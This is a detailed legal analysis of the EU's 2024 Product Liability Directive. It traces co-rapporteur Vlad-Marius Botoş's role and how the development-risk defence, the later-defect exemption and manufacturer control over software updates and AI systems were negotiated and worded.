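# Vlad-Marius Botoş on the development-risk defence, software updates and manufacturer control over AI

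## What was Botoş's part in the new product liability law, and what did it have to settle?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) governs when a company must compensate someone harmed by its defective product. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers software and AI systems as well as ordinary goods. Vlad-Marius Botoş, a Romanian member of the European Parliament in the liberal Renew group, was co-rapporteur on the bill with Pascal Arimont, a Belgian member of the centre-right EPP group. Co-rapporteurs jointly draft Parliament's position and lead its negotiators in talks with the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments.

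Among other things, the bill had to settle whether a company is liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered, and whether it is liable for defects that arise after the sale while it still controls the product.

### Liability without fault

In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person has to show that somebody was careless. In a product liability case, they have to prove only that there was damage, that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test doesn't depend on how the manufacturer behaved, so a manufacturer that tested everything it could think of may still have to pay.

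The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) contains the final text. In its second recital (one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs before the articles), the lawmakers justify liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technological production fairly. Proof can still be hard to obtain when the product is complicated, so under the new law courts can order companies to disclose evidence and, in difficult cases, can presume a defect or a causal link.

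Once the claimant has made the case, the company can try to prove an exemption. Some exemptions are narrow, such as the one for a distributor that never made the product available. The two that matter most for software are broader:

- Under the development-risk defence, a company is not liable if it proves that the most advanced accessible knowledge could not have revealed the defect.
- Under the later-defect exemption, a company is not liable if the defect probably did not exist when the product was placed on the market, meaning its first supply on the EU market in the course of business.

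Both depend on a date. For a kettle the date is easy to identify, because the manufacturer has no more to do with how it works once it is sold. But a manufacturer might sell a robot lawnmower in 2027 and update it over the internet in 2029, and the update might stop the mower from recognising a child's foot. Because the defect did not exist in 2027, the later-defect exemption, read literally, would release the manufacturer from liability even though it wrote the faulty code.

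The development-risk defence raises a similar problem. Suppose the mower had a flaw from the start that no expert could have found in 2027, but in 2028 researchers publish a way of detecting it, and the company could send out a repair the same week. Whether the flaw was undiscoverable now depends on which year the court considers. AI that keeps learning after the sale complicates this further, because a dangerous behaviour may have been learned during use, without any faulty update. The lawmakers dealt with these cases largely through the manufacturer's control, the legal test for whether a manufacturer is still liable for changes to a product after sale.

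### Software and AI as products

These questions arise only if software is a product, which was open to argument under the 1985 Directive. In the recitals to the new law, the lawmakers name the meaning of "product" as a particular source of legal uncertainty. In its 2022 proposal, the European Commission, which drafts EU bills, treated software as a product, AI systems as software, and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer.

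The final text still counts software as a product. The European Parliament (2023) added in its negotiating position, report A9-0291/2023, that this applies whether the customer reaches the software over a network or rents it as a service, and the final text has wording to the same effect. An AI system that runs only on its provider's servers is therefore a product too. Digital services can count as components of a product when the product needs them to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer controls them. The final recitals give the example of traffic data supplied continuously to a navigation system; the European Parliamentary Research Service (2023) mentions navigation services in autonomous vehicles.

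The law does not treat information as a product, so it does not cover e-books or source code by itself. It also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity. However, a company that builds such software into something it sells can be liable for defects the software introduces.

According to the S&D Group's *New liability rules for defective products fit for digital age*, the Socialists led the opposition to a right-wing bloc that resisted applying the rules to every type of software. The dispute was over standalone programs. The Socialists thought it indefensible to compensate the victim of a faulty smart fire alarm but not the victim of a faulty computer program. This is one party's account of its own success, but a passage in Parliament's negotiating position seems to reflect a dispute of this kind. In it, Parliament asked courts to consider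 the software producer's "original intent" when ordinarily low-risk software ends up in a product with higher safety expectations. The corresponding recital of the final text contains no such request.

### From appointment to law

Parliament gave the bill to two committees jointly, and each appointed a rapporteur on 31 January 2023. Botoş was rapporteur for the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection, and Arimont for the Committee on Legal Affairs.

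The committees considered their draft report (PE745.537) at a one-hour joint meeting on 26 April 2023, recorded in the European Parliament's Greek-language minutes, *Πρακτικά* (2023). Parltrack's *Liability for defective products*, a page on a site that follows Parliament's files, lists 387 amendments proposed by other members. It also lists nine shadow rapporteurs, the members who negotiate a report on behalf of the political groups. By the autumn they had agreed on enough for the committees to adopt seven compromise amendments, as Agence Europe's *Product liability MEPs adopt their position* reported.

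On 9 October 2023 the committees adopted the report by 33 votes to 2, with no abstentions. Support ranged from The Left to the nationalist ID group. Eugen Jurzyca of the conservative ECR group and the unattached member Miroslav Radačovský voted against. Jurzyca and a fellow ECR member, Kosma Złotowski, attached a minority position arguing that the 1985 Directive had worked well on the whole and that nobody had analysed the net effect of replacing it. In a separate vote, members supported opening talks with the Council by 27 to 0, according to the minutes (European Parliament, 2023).

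Those talks, known as the trilogue, are closed meetings in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission agree a common text. They took about two months. The Council of the EU (2024) dates the deal to 14 December 2023 in an information note of 24 January 2024, and records that the member states' representatives had confirmed it.

Parliament approved the deal in plenary on 12 March 2024, by 543 votes to 6 with 58 abstentions. It voted on a single amendment, number 118, which contained the whole agreed text. The 117 amendments from the committee report had already served as the negotiating mandate. The European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2024) lists the file that day only among the votes, with no debate or explanations of vote.

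The remaining steps were formal. Parliament approved the lawyers' and translators' corrections in September 2024, and the Council adopted the law in October. The two institutions signed it on 23 October and it was published on 18 November, according to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still govern products placed on the market before then, so as of early December 2026 no court can have decided a claim under the new ones.

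### What Botoş said

Botoş commented at each of the three political milestones, in a few sentences for Parliament's press releases. After the committee vote in October 2023, he spoke of balance and of legal clarity for software and the loss of data. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Better protection for consumers against damages by defective products* carries the statement. Agence Europe reported another remark from that week, about how the text included the political groups' key elements.

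Botoş explained the purpose of the revision most fully in the December statement, in the European Parliament's *Deal to better protect consumers from damages caused by defective products*. Botoş called the revision long awaited and said that liability law had to adapt to new legislation and innovative products, and that all Europeans should have the same right to compensation when damage occurs. But Botoş also said the work had to be done carefully, "to ensure a balance and encourage innovation".

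In March 2024, after the plenary vote, Botoş described the update as necessary and welcome. Arimont was more specific in a statement that IEU Monitoring prints next to Botoş's. He said the directive makes sure that defective software, apps and AI lead to liability, while protecting start-ups in the digital sector.

Parltrack's *Plenary speeches of Vlad-Marius BOTOŞ* lists 169 speeches, only one of which concerns this bill. It was a "short presentation" on 11 March 2024, the evening before the vote. The list gives the speech's title and date but not its text.

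Botoş is not known to have taken a public position on the development-risk defence or on software updates. The themes of the press statements, including balance, are compatible with almost any answer to either question. Somebody who wants to encourage innovation might keep the defence so that companies are willing to sell new products, while somebody who wants equal rights for all Europeans might abolish it because the victim of an undiscoverable defect is just as badly hurt as the victim of an obvious one.

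Parliament's negotiating position suggests what encouraging innovation could mean in practice. It would have exempted a software manufacturer from liability if the manufacturer was a micro or small enterprise when it placed the software on the market and another business was liable for the damage. The text came from the committees, and Botoş's vote for it shows that he accepted the package, but not that he wrote the clause.

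### How far a joint report shows one author's view

The same caution applies to the whole report. Its amendments are a compromise that 33 members, from six political groups and the non-attached members, could vote for after months of bargaining with the shadow rapporteurs. The explanatory statement at the end is somewhat closer to Botoş's own views, since it sets out in general terms what "the Co-Rapporteurs" believe. But the two co-rapporteurs came from different parties, and the statement doesn't distinguish between their views.

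The main theme of the explanatory statement is a fair allocation of risk. The co-rapporteurs want to strengthen consumer protection across the EU without overburdening companies, which they fear would lead to fewer innovative products, higher prices and less choice. They oppose a general reversal of the burden of proof. They do not discuss the development-risk defence or software updates in the statement, although the amendments in the same document deal with both.

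The explanatory statement and the amendments also contradict each other. The co-rapporteurs write that EU data protection law already deals appropriately with lost or corrupted data and that they see no need to bring it into product liability. Yet the amendments grant compensation for the destruction or irreversible corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally, if the loss exceeds 1,000 euros. Botoş also spoke of legal clarity for this kind of harm in the press release on the vote.

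A similar gap opens on the burden of proof, over how strong a claimant's case must be before a court may presume a defect:

| Text | How probable the defect must be |
|---|---|
| Commission's 2022 proposal | likely |
| Co-rapporteurs' explanatory statement | highly likely |
| Parliament's adopted amendments | possible |
| Deal of December 2023 | likely |

The simplest explanation is that the explanatory statement dates from the draft report of spring 2023 and nobody updated it after the committees changed the text. If so, it preserves the co-rapporteurs' opening position, which was more favourable to companies than the Commission's bill, at least on data loss and proof. The committees then made Parliament's position on proof more favourable to claimants than the Commission's, and the trilogue restored the original standard. This is an inference from two mismatches, and it cannot show whether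 Botoş, Arimont or both wanted the stricter line.

An annex to the report lists 28 bodies that gave input during drafting. By a rough count, 22 are companies or trade associations, including Google, Meta, Amazon, Miele and several insurers' bodies. Three are national governments' missions to the EU. The others include BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, and the Arad office of Romania's consumer protection authority. The Arad office is the only Romanian entry and probably became involved through Botoş, but the annex refers only to "the rapporteur" and does not show which of the two rapporteurs had each contact. The list is voluntary, and a name on it is evidence that a body was in contact with a rapporteur, but not that it influenced the draft.

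## Should a company escape liability for a defect nobody could have discovered?

The Commission, Parliament and Council all kept the development-risk defence in their versions of the bill. They disagreed about who could use it, which year's scientific knowledge should count, and whether a member state could exclude it from its own law.

### What the company has to prove

The defence matters only if the claimant would otherwise win. The company then has to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect at the relevant time.

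That is a heavy burden, largely because of the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), case C-300/95. The Commission had accused the UK of implementing the defence incorrectly in its Consumer Protection Act 1987, but it lost. According to a case summary, *Commission v United Kingdom (Judgment)*, the British provision did not conflict with the 1985 Directive. The Court also explained what a producer has to prove. Izquierdo Grau (2024), in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, quotes the key paragraph, which sets an objective test that includes the most advanced level of knowledge, regardless of what the company itself knew.

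The knowledge must also have been accessible. If a university laboratory had published a way of detecting the flaw, a manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that all its competitors missed the flaw too. An unpublished result inside a rival's laboratory probably doesn't count against the manufacturer. Izquierdo Grau, a private-law scholar in Barcelona, adds that machine translation and AI have made research easier to find, so it is harder for a company to plead ignorance.

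The test is whether the defect could have been discovered, regardless of cost. A company that could have found it with an existing but expensive method has no obvious way to use the defence. But a company doesn't need the defence merely because somebody later made a safer product. Article 7(3) of the final text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products and repealing Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2024), provides that a better product or a later update does not by itself make the earlier version defective.

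### The 1985 compromise

Izquierdo Grau traces the defence to thalidomide, a drug that went on sale in Germany in 1957 without needing a prescription. Doctors gave it to pregnant women for nausea, and about 4,000 babies were born with malformations. Germany responded with its Medicines Act of 1976, which made drug companies liable even for risks that science could not yet detect.

A proposed European directive published the same year contained a similar rule for products in general. In 1979, Parliament proposed an exemption for undiscoverable defects. The member states could not agree on it, so the 1985 Directive compromised. Article 7(e) gave producers the defence, and Article 15(1)(b) let each state exclude it.

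Several states excluded the defence for products that many people swallow or receive in hospital. Izquierdo Grau cites Spain, which excluded it for medicines and food, and France and Germany, which excluded it for blood products and pharmaceuticals.

### How each institution worded the clause

| Text | Who may use the defence | When knowledge is measured | Can a state exclude it? |
|---|---|---|---|
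| 1985 Directive, Article 7(e) | Producers | When the producer put the product into circulation | Yes |
| 2022 proposal, Article 10(1)(e) | Manufacturers | At placing on the market or putting into service, or in the period of the manufacturer's control | No |
| Council mandate, June 2023 | Economic operators, according to recital 39 | As in the 2022 proposal | Yes |
| Parliament's negotiating position, October 2023 | Economic operators | At placing on the market, putting into service or the last update under the manufacturer's control | No amendment on this |
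| 2024 Directive, Article 11(1)(e) | Economic operators | As in the 2022 proposal | Yes, under conditions |

"Putting into service" covers products such as lifts, which may have their first use without having been on the market before.

Under the 1985 Directive, an importer counted as a producer and so had the defence as well. The Commission's 2022 proposal treated importers separately, and its clause on the defence began "in the case of a manufacturer", so importers would have lost it. A claimant who lost against a manufacturer outside the EU because the defect was undiscoverable could then have recovered from the importer for the same defect.

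Parliament's committees closed that route by removing the restriction to manufacturers in Amendment 102 of the European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a directive on liability for defective products* (2023). They also changed the matching recital to refer to economic operators in Amendment 41. Both amendments are committee texts, and Botoş voted for them as part of the whole package. The Council of the EU had made the same change to the recital four months before the committees voted, in its negotiating mandate, *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products* (2023).

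The final text keeps the extension, which favours businesses over injured people. But the defence for importers and distributors depends on how long the product stayed within the manufacturer's control, even though they may have no means of updating it themselves. If they have to pay, Article 14 lets them pursue the manufacturer under national law.

Amendment 41 also added the word "general" to the recital's reference to the state of scientific and technical knowledge. This could have weakened the test, because a company might have argued that a finding in one specialist journal was not yet part of general knowledge, although the same sentence of the recital still referred to the most advanced level. The word was still in square brackets in the Council of the EU's working paper of 8 December 2023, *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products* (2023). A drafting comment there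 warned that it was important to understand how the addition would affect the existing scope of the defence. The final recital omits the word.

### Which year's knowledge counts

Under the 1985 Directive, the defence depended on scientific knowledge on the day the producer put the product into circulation. Later discoveries were irrelevant, even if the manufacturer could easily have acted on them. The Commission's proposal added the whole period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control.

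Parliament's Amendment 102 replaced that period with a single moment. The amendment is not quite grammatical, but on its most natural reading a court would have looked at knowledge when the manufacturer supplied the last update or let somebody else supply it. The negotiators had not agreed on a version by the trilogue of 23 October 2023. The European Parliament's *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products* (2023), the working table for that meeting, shows the three institutions' wordings side by side but no draft agreement. The negotiators eventually dropped the reference to the last update and returned to the Commission's wording.

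The difference shows up when knowledge advances after the sale. Suppose a robot lawnmower goes on the market in March 2027 with a flaw that no expert could find. In June 2028 researchers publish a method that would reveal it, and in 2030 the flaw causes an injury.

| What the manufacturer does after the sale | 1985 Directive | Parliament's position | 2024 Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has no means of updating the mower | Defence available | Defence available | Defence available |
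| It sends its last update in January 2028 but could still send more | Defence available | Defence available | Defence fails |
| It sends its last update in January 2029 | Defence available | Defence fails | Defence fails |

The middle row shows a weakness in Parliament's version. The manufacturer had two years before the accident in which it could have repaired the mower, but it would have kept the defence because it did nothing. It would have lost the defence if it had sent an update, even one that only added a language to the menu. A company worried about new research would therefore have had a reason to stop updating its older products.

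Parliament's approach had some merit, because an update gives the court a definite date, and a company already working on its software can check it against current research. But Amendment 41 undercut the certainty about the date, because the committees left the recital referring to the period "while the product was within their control", although the article referred to a single moment.

The results for the 2024 Directive depend on two things. The first is that a manufacturer still controls a product while it can send updates, which the lawmakers accept in recital 19. The second is the meaning of "or" in Article 11(1)(e), which lists the placing on the market, the putting into service "or" the period of control. A company might argue that it can choose whichever of the three suits it. It would then need to prove only that the defect was undiscoverable in 2027, and the added period would rarely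 make a difference.

The better reading is that the defence applies only if the defect remained undiscoverable throughout the period of control. In recital 52, the European Parliament and Council of the EU mention only that period when they describe the defence. A recital can't override an article, but a court can use it to choose between two possible meanings. On this reading, the final law is stricter on manufacturers of connected products than the position Botoş and the committees adopted.

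The rule may even be too strict in one situation. If the mower injured somebody in May 2028, a month before the researchers published their method, the manufacturer would still have control of the mower in June. If a court applied the rule literally, the defence would fail because of knowledge that arrived after the injury. A court would probably disregard that later knowledge, but Article 11 does not expressly require it to.

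All of this concerns a flaw that was in the product from the start. If an update introduces the flaw, the later-defect exemption matters too.

### The case for and against the defence

According to Izquierdo Grau, most respondents to the Commission's consultation opposed abolishing the defence, while legal scholars were more divided. That result shows the defence had organised support, but a consultation isn't a representative survey.

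The usual argument for the defence is that it protects innovation. Liability for a discoverable defect gives a company a reason to test more. But a company cannot test for a defect that no existing method would reveal, so holding it liable might only discourage it from selling new products. This argument is strongest for a company that has already done all the testing that science allows.

However, liability for undiscoverable defects would give a company a reason to consider other changes besides testing, such as delaying a launch, starting with a small number of customers or paying for research into better tests. Whether that would be worth the lost or delayed products is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a cancer drug and a robot lawnmower.

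On the day of the political deal, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued in *Product Liability Directive* (2023) that the defence could create a perverse incentive in AI, because companies, rather than universities, hold most of the data and computing infrastructure for safety research. Such research could "take a backseat as a result".

The objective test depends on the state of knowledge, which an AI developer may be able to influence. A drug company cannot easily limit what is known about its products, because hospitals and universities also study them. The developer of a large AI model, however, may be the only organisation able to do the relevant experiments. The defence may remain open if it never looks for new tests, whereas it could hardly claim that a dangerous flaw was undiscoverable after inventing a test that found it.

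Shrishak makes the defence sound a little more generous to companies than it is. A company has to prove that the defect could not be discovered, not just that nobody knew about it. If established methods would have revealed the flaw when applied to the company's own data, the defence fails even if the company never ran them. Shrishak also places the test at the time of sale, whereas the final text adds the period in which the manufacturer controls the product. A developer that can still update its model could therefore lose the defence if outside researchers later find a way to detect the defect. The objection is narrower with these corrections but still serious, because a company can benefit from not developing new tests even though it cannot benefit from skipping known ones.

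In recital 52, the lawmakers justify the defence as a "fair apportionment of risk". But in recital 2 they use the same idea to justify liability without fault, so appealing to fairness doesn't settle whether the company should escape liability. It seems unfair to make a company pay for something that nobody in the world could have prevented, but it seems at least as unfair to make the injured person bear the whole loss, since they had even less chance of discovering the defect and received none of the profits. The company can also spread the cost over its customers through its prices, at least if it can estimate that cost.

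The argument from insurance rests on that last condition. Insurers calculate premiums from the likely number and size of claims, and they have no data on either for a defect that nobody can yet imagine. Recital 56 of the 2024 Directive makes pricing harder still by ruling out national ceilings on liability.

The problem is real, but discoverable defects pose it too. Insurers already cover defects that manufacturers could have found but missed, and nobody can list those in advance. Exposure is also limited in time, because claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on the market, or after 25 years for injuries that emerge slowly. Germany's drug industry has operated under liability for development risks since the late 1970s. This suggests a large industry can cope with it, although it gives little indication of the premium a small software company would face.

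Parliament's committees asked in Amendment 116 that the Commission's future reviews of the law include information on the availability of insurance. Article 20 now contains a similar requirement, and the first report is due in December 2030.

The committees adopted no amendment to delete the defence. The two ECR members didn't mention it in their minority position either, though they complained about the burden of proof and the definition of damage. One of the 387 amendments from other members could still have proposed deletion and been dropped during negotiations over the compromise text.

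### National exclusions under Article 18

Shrishak hoped that many member states would exclude the defence in their own laws. The Commission's proposal would have prevented this by removing an option that states had held since 1985. Izquierdo Grau called the removal the main innovation in the Commission's treatment of the defence. Companies could have relied on the defence throughout the EU for every kind of product, including the medicines and food for which Spain had excluded it.

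The member states' governments, acting through the Council, restored the option. They added Article -15 to their mandate of June 2023, with a recital explaining that some states might regard the defence as an undue limit on the protection of people. Parliament's position contained nothing equivalent. According to a comment in the working paper of 8 December, the recital depended on the final outcome on Article -15, so the point was apparently still open six days before the deal. The Council's text then became Article 18 of the 2024 Directive with few changes.

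Article 18 treats existing exclusions of the defence differently from new ones. A state that already excludes the defence may keep its rule and need only send the text to the Commission by 9 December 2026. It does not have to justify the rule or limit it to particular products.

A state that wants to introduce an exclusion, or amend an existing one, has to meet three conditions:

- The measure must be limited to specific categories of products.
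- Public interest objectives must justify it. Recital 59 gives public policy, public security and public health as examples.
- It must be proportionate, meaning that it is suitable for achieving its objective and goes no further than necessary.

The state sends the Commission its draft and a justification, and the Commission informs the other states. The Commission may then issue an opinion within six months. The state cannot bring the measure into effect until the Commission gives its opinion or the six months end. States have no deadline for new exclusions, but a state that notified one after 9 June 2026 would have to wait until after the new regime begins, unless the Commission gave its opinion early.

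Izquierdo Grau expected the Commission's involvement to ensure uniformity. That seems optimistic, because the Commission does not have to give an opinion and any opinion it gives is not binding. Izquierdo Grau also saw a danger that AI companies would be able to use the defence in some states and not in others, which Article 18 permits. One state could try to exclude the defence for AI systems, or for a narrower category such as autonomous vehicles, while another state kept it for both. The state excluding the defence would still have to show why public health or another public interest required the exclusion.

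In early December 2026, the list of retained exclusions is not final because the notification deadline is still a few days away. France, Germany and Spain can all keep older exclusions. Germany may not need Article 18 for medicines, since recital 10 preserves the right to claim under special national liability systems for pharmaceuticals.

Izquierdo Grau's examples of states with exclusions do not include Romania, Botoş's own country, but the list is incomplete, so Romania may not always have kept the defence in full. Under the 2024 Directive, companies can use the defence in every member state, including Romania, except where national law validly excludes it.

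## When is a manufacturer liable for a defect that a software update creates?

When an update introduces a flaw after the sale, the later-defect exemption matters more than the development-risk defence.

### The gap in the 1985 Directive

PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Product liability*, the organiser's summary of a panel discussion on 24 January 2023, paraphrases Omar Ennaji, a legal and policy officer at the European Commission. Ennaji explained that the 1985 rules focused on when a product was placed on the market. But software keeps changing after that, so an update can make a product defective when it is already in somebody's home. If the old rules stayed, he said, the manufacturer would not be liable for a defect that the update introduced.

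The manufacturer had to prove only that the defect probably arose later. It might have been able to do so with its own release records, even though the same evidence would also show its mistake.

A claimant could argue that the update was itself a product, which went on the market on the day of the download. That argument worked only if the court accepted software as a product, and Ennaji noted that member states still differed on this. The claimant could also sue for negligence. How much the gap mattered therefore depended on the country.

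This gap will also take years to close, because a device sold in 2025 normally stays under the old rules even if the faulty update arrives in 2028.

### The exception for software

The Commission's solution was to keep the exemption but add exceptions to it, and Parliament and the Council accepted that structure. Under Article 11(2) of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a business cannot use the later-defect exemption if the defect is due to one of these things and it is within the manufacturer's control:

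- a related service, meaning a digital service that the product needs for one of its functions
- software, including updates and upgrades
- a lack of updates necessary to maintain safety, which the next section covers
- a substantial modification, meaning a change after sale large enough, under product safety rules, for the result to count as a new product.

For the manufacturer's own software, it now hardly matters when the defect arose. Suppose a fire destroys a device, and the experts cannot agree whether the flaw was in the original software or in a later update. The claimant doesn't have to find out which, because the exemption doesn't cover flaws in the original software and the exception removes it for flaws in the update.

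The exception also prevents an importer from using the exemption if the manufacturer's update caused the damage, even though the importer had no part in writing or sending it.

### Control by decision or by ability

Everything then depends on what "manufacturer's control" means. The definition changed considerably between the proposal and the final law.

| Text | Acts that give the manufacturer control | When it still controls a product after sale |
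|---|---|---|
| 2022 proposal, Article 4(5) | Authorising a third party's component or update, or a modification | No general rule |
| Parliament's negotiating position, Amendments 54 and 16 | Acting itself, or explicitly authorising or consenting to the specific update | In so far as it decides to supply updates, or authorises or consents to somebody else supplying them |
| Council mandate, June 2023 | Acting itself, or authorising or consenting | While it has the ability to supply updates, itself or through a third party |
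| 2024 Directive, Article 4(5) | As in the Council mandate | As in the Council mandate |

The Commission's definition referred only to what a manufacturer authorises, so it did not clearly cover updates that the manufacturer itself sent. A recital filled this gap by including software that the manufacturer supplies. Another recital went much further for related services, where a recommendation by the manufacturer was enough.

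In Amendment 54, the European Parliament fixed this omission by adding actions that the manufacturer "performs". It also narrowed the test for third parties by requiring the manufacturer's explicit approval and referring to "the specific software updates", so a general licence to write software for the device might not have been enough. But the committees were inconsistent. Amendment 16, the matching recital, omits the word "explicitly", and they left two recitals under which a manufacturer could have control because it "otherwise influences" a third party's supply.

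Amendment 16 also made the manufacturer's control after the sale depend on its decision to supply updates. Both amendments are committee texts, so they do not show which test Botoş preferred.

The Council of the EU instead based its version on the manufacturer's ability to supply updates, and that version became law almost word for word. The final definition has neither "and" nor "or" between the manufacturer's acts and this ability. But the two appear separately in recitals 18 and 19, so either should be enough.

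Suppose a manufacturer announces in 2030 that it will send no more updates to a device, but keeps the servers and access keys it would need to send one. Under Amendment 16 its control would probably end with that decision, whereas under the 2024 Directive it continues until the manufacturer can no longer send updates.

The two tests give the same result when the manufacturer sends a faulty update, because it both decided to send the update and was able to. They give different results when it sends nothing. This difference matters for missing updates and for the period over which a court measures scientific knowledge. It can also affect whether a product counts as defective, because under Article 7(2)(e) a court considers when the product left the manufacturer's control.

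If the test were whether a company had decided to keep supplying updates, the company could end its responsibility by announcing that it would stop. The ability test prevents this, but it gives the company a reason to shut down the update channel permanently, which would leave owners worse off if someone later found a dangerous flaw. The Council's recital referred to "technical ability", but the final one refers only to "ability". A company might therefore argue that it lost control when a contract or licence expired, even though its servers still worked.

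### A faulty update to a heating controller

Suppose a company sells a home heating controller in March 2027. In January 2029 an update disables the temperature cut-off, the heating system overheats and the house catches fire. The table shows whether the controller's manufacturer could use the later-defect exemption under each text. The 1985 column assumes that the old rules still applied and that the court did not treat the update as a separate product.

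| Who supplied the update | 1985 Directive | 2022 proposal | Parliament's position | Council mandate and 2024 Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maker | Yes | No | No | No |
| An authorised third party | Yes | No | No, if the maker explicitly approved that update | No |
| An unauthorised third party | Yes | Yes, unless the maker influenced the supply | Probably yes | Probably yes |

The maker might authorise a third party, such as an energy company, to send its own updates to the controller. Recital 18 contains almost the same example, a smart home appliance whose manufacturer consents to a third party's updates. Under Parliament's wording, the maker could have argued that it had approved the energy company's service in general but not this particular update. That argument is much harder to make under the final text.

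The energy company is also liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component. The homeowner can claim the whole loss from either company, and the one that pays can normally claim against the other. A product's manufacturer can waive that right by contract if the software came from a micro or small enterprise, but this doesn't reduce what the homeowner can claim.

A manufacturer can also consent through the way it presents its product. In recital 50, the lawmakers describe a smart television that the manufacturer presents as including a video app, although the buyer has to download the app from another company's website. The television manufacturer is liable if the app is defective.

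In the unauthorised case, the homeowner installs an update from a firm unconnected with the manufacturer. The manufacturer does not consent merely by making this technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it. The Council introduced these limits in its mandate, and they are a concession to manufacturers compared with the Commission's recital on recommendations.

A claimant might argue that the manufacturer is liable for an unrelated third party's update because the manufacturer can send updates and so controls the product. Article 11(2) applies "provided that it is within the manufacturer's control", and "it" could grammatically mean the product. On that reading, almost any manufacturer of a connected device would be liable for software from unrelated third parties. A court will probably follow the narrower reading supported by Recital 50, under which the manufacturer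 must have supplied, authorised or consented to the software itself. If weak security let the third party's update in, the weak security may be a separate defect.

The homeowner can instead claim against the firm that wrote the update, because software is a product and its developer is a manufacturer. But if the update is non-commercial open-source software, the homeowner may have no one to claim against under these rules.

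### When an update makes a new product

Some updates change a device so much that the law treats it as new. The committees defined such a substantial modification in Amendment 66, the Council used nearly the same words, and the definition survived as Article 4(18). A court looks first at the threshold in product safety law. If there is none, the change has to meet two conditions:

- It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
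- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the level of risk.

Disabling a temperature cut-off increases the risk. The maker might argue that the controller's performance hasn't changed because it still heats the house as before. The homeowner could answer that switching off at a dangerous temperature was part of its performance, which seems the stronger argument.

A third party that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer, but it can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part the modification did not affect. The original manufacturer cannot avoid liability for its own substantial modification by arguing that the defect arose after the sale.

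The committees were concerned about firms that keep old devices working after the manufacturer has ended support. In Amendment 29, the European Parliament wrote that such third-party updates could benefit the environment and that the directive should not affect them disproportionately. The final recital omits this passage but says that businesses carrying out repairs or "other operations" short of a substantial modification should not be liable. A firm whose small update caused a fire might rely on that, but it would be difficult because the articles, which take precedence over the recital, make software a product.

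### Amendments 100 and 103

Amendment 100 added an update rule to the exemption itself. A business would have lost the exemption if the defect came from an update or other supply that it controlled, or from its failure to provide a legally required update. For manufacturers, this mostly repeated the exception that the Commission had already written in the next paragraph.

The difference between the Commission's exception and Amendment 100 could have mattered for a distributor that sent out its own faulty update without the manufacturer's approval. The Commission's exception covers only things within the manufacturer's control, so the distributor might keep the exemption, whereas Amendment 100 would have removed it. This would have made little practical difference, because a distributor is normally liable only if it fails to identify a business further up the supply chain. The final Article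 11(1)(c) contains none of this wording.

Amendment 103 favoured manufacturers by limiting the exception for software and updates to "the reasonably expected lifespan of the product". Suppose a court decided that the heating controller was expected to last eight years, until March 2035, and the maker sent the faulty update in January 2036. The exception would no longer have applied, so the maker could have claimed the exemption. But Amendment 100, which the committees also adopted, would have denied the maker the exemption, because it covered any update and had no time limit.

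The negotiators dropped the limit. Expected lifespan remains only in recital 30, as one of the things a court considers when deciding how safe the public can expect a product to be. Dropping the limit seems right for updates that a company actually sends, since an old controller can start a house fire as easily as a new one, and the company chose to change it. The best argument for the limit is that companies might otherwise stop improving old devices.

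### Does an update restart the ten-year limit?

The European Parliament tried to adapt the ten-year limit on claims to updates in Amendment 109, but the text is inconsistent. Under the opening part, the ten years run from the last update under the manufacturer's control that caused the damage. Under the final sentence, an update that is not a substantial modification "shall not trigger or restart the limitation period".

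They could be reconciled if a harmful update starts its own ten-year period, while a harmless one does not change the original period. The word "trigger" makes that reading difficult, because it seems to rule out a separate period as well.

The lawmakers kept the idea in the final sentence and dropped the rest. Under Article 17 of the 2024 Directive, a new ten-year period begins only when somebody supplies a substantially modified product. Under Recital 40, a product substantially modified by an update counts as supplied at the time of the modification. Other updates do not affect the original product's period.

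If the controller sold in March 2027 and updated in January 2036 causes the fire in June 2037, the homeowner is too late to claim under the original period, which ended in March 2037. If the update was a substantial modification, however, the homeowner has until January 2046. Whether the homeowner can claim for the same damage therefore depends on how much the update changed the controller.

The homeowner could also argue that the update was itself the defective product, because software can be a product in its own right and Recital 58 refers only to the period for "the original product". If the court agreed, the ten-year period for the update would run from 2036. The directive does not clearly settle this.

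### Industry's objections

CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, called for more safeguards on updates. There is a reasonable case for them, because each update carries some risk of a new defect, so a company that sends fifty is more exposed than one that sends none. Parliament's text had several provisions that could have worked as safeguards, including explicit approval of third-party updates and the lifespan limit, but neither survived.

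Fabian Ladda of the delivery platform Wolt said at the January 2023 discussion that smaller businesses often lack the resources to work out whether new legislation covers them, and that a platform like Wolt may never see or touch the product, which makes defects hard to judge. Earlier in the discussion, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles, Ennaji had said that he saw no legal justification for making liability depend on a company's size. He had also argued that clearer rules would help smaller firms get insurance, because insurers tend to cover only what they know, but this prediction is still untested.

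A platform that only connects buyers and sellers can usually avoid liability by naming a responsible business in the EU within a month, which weakens Ladda's point about platforms. The worry that liability will discourage updates is more serious. A company that stops all updates may be liable for failing to send one that safety requires, but it can avoid some risk by sending fewer optional features.

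That drawback is probably acceptable for a heating controller. The manufacturer can test a new feature in a few homes before sending it to everyone, while the homeowner has no practical way to check the code. The case for more safeguards is stronger for third-party software, because a manufacturer may have agreed to an outside service years earlier without a chance to inspect the update that caused the fire.

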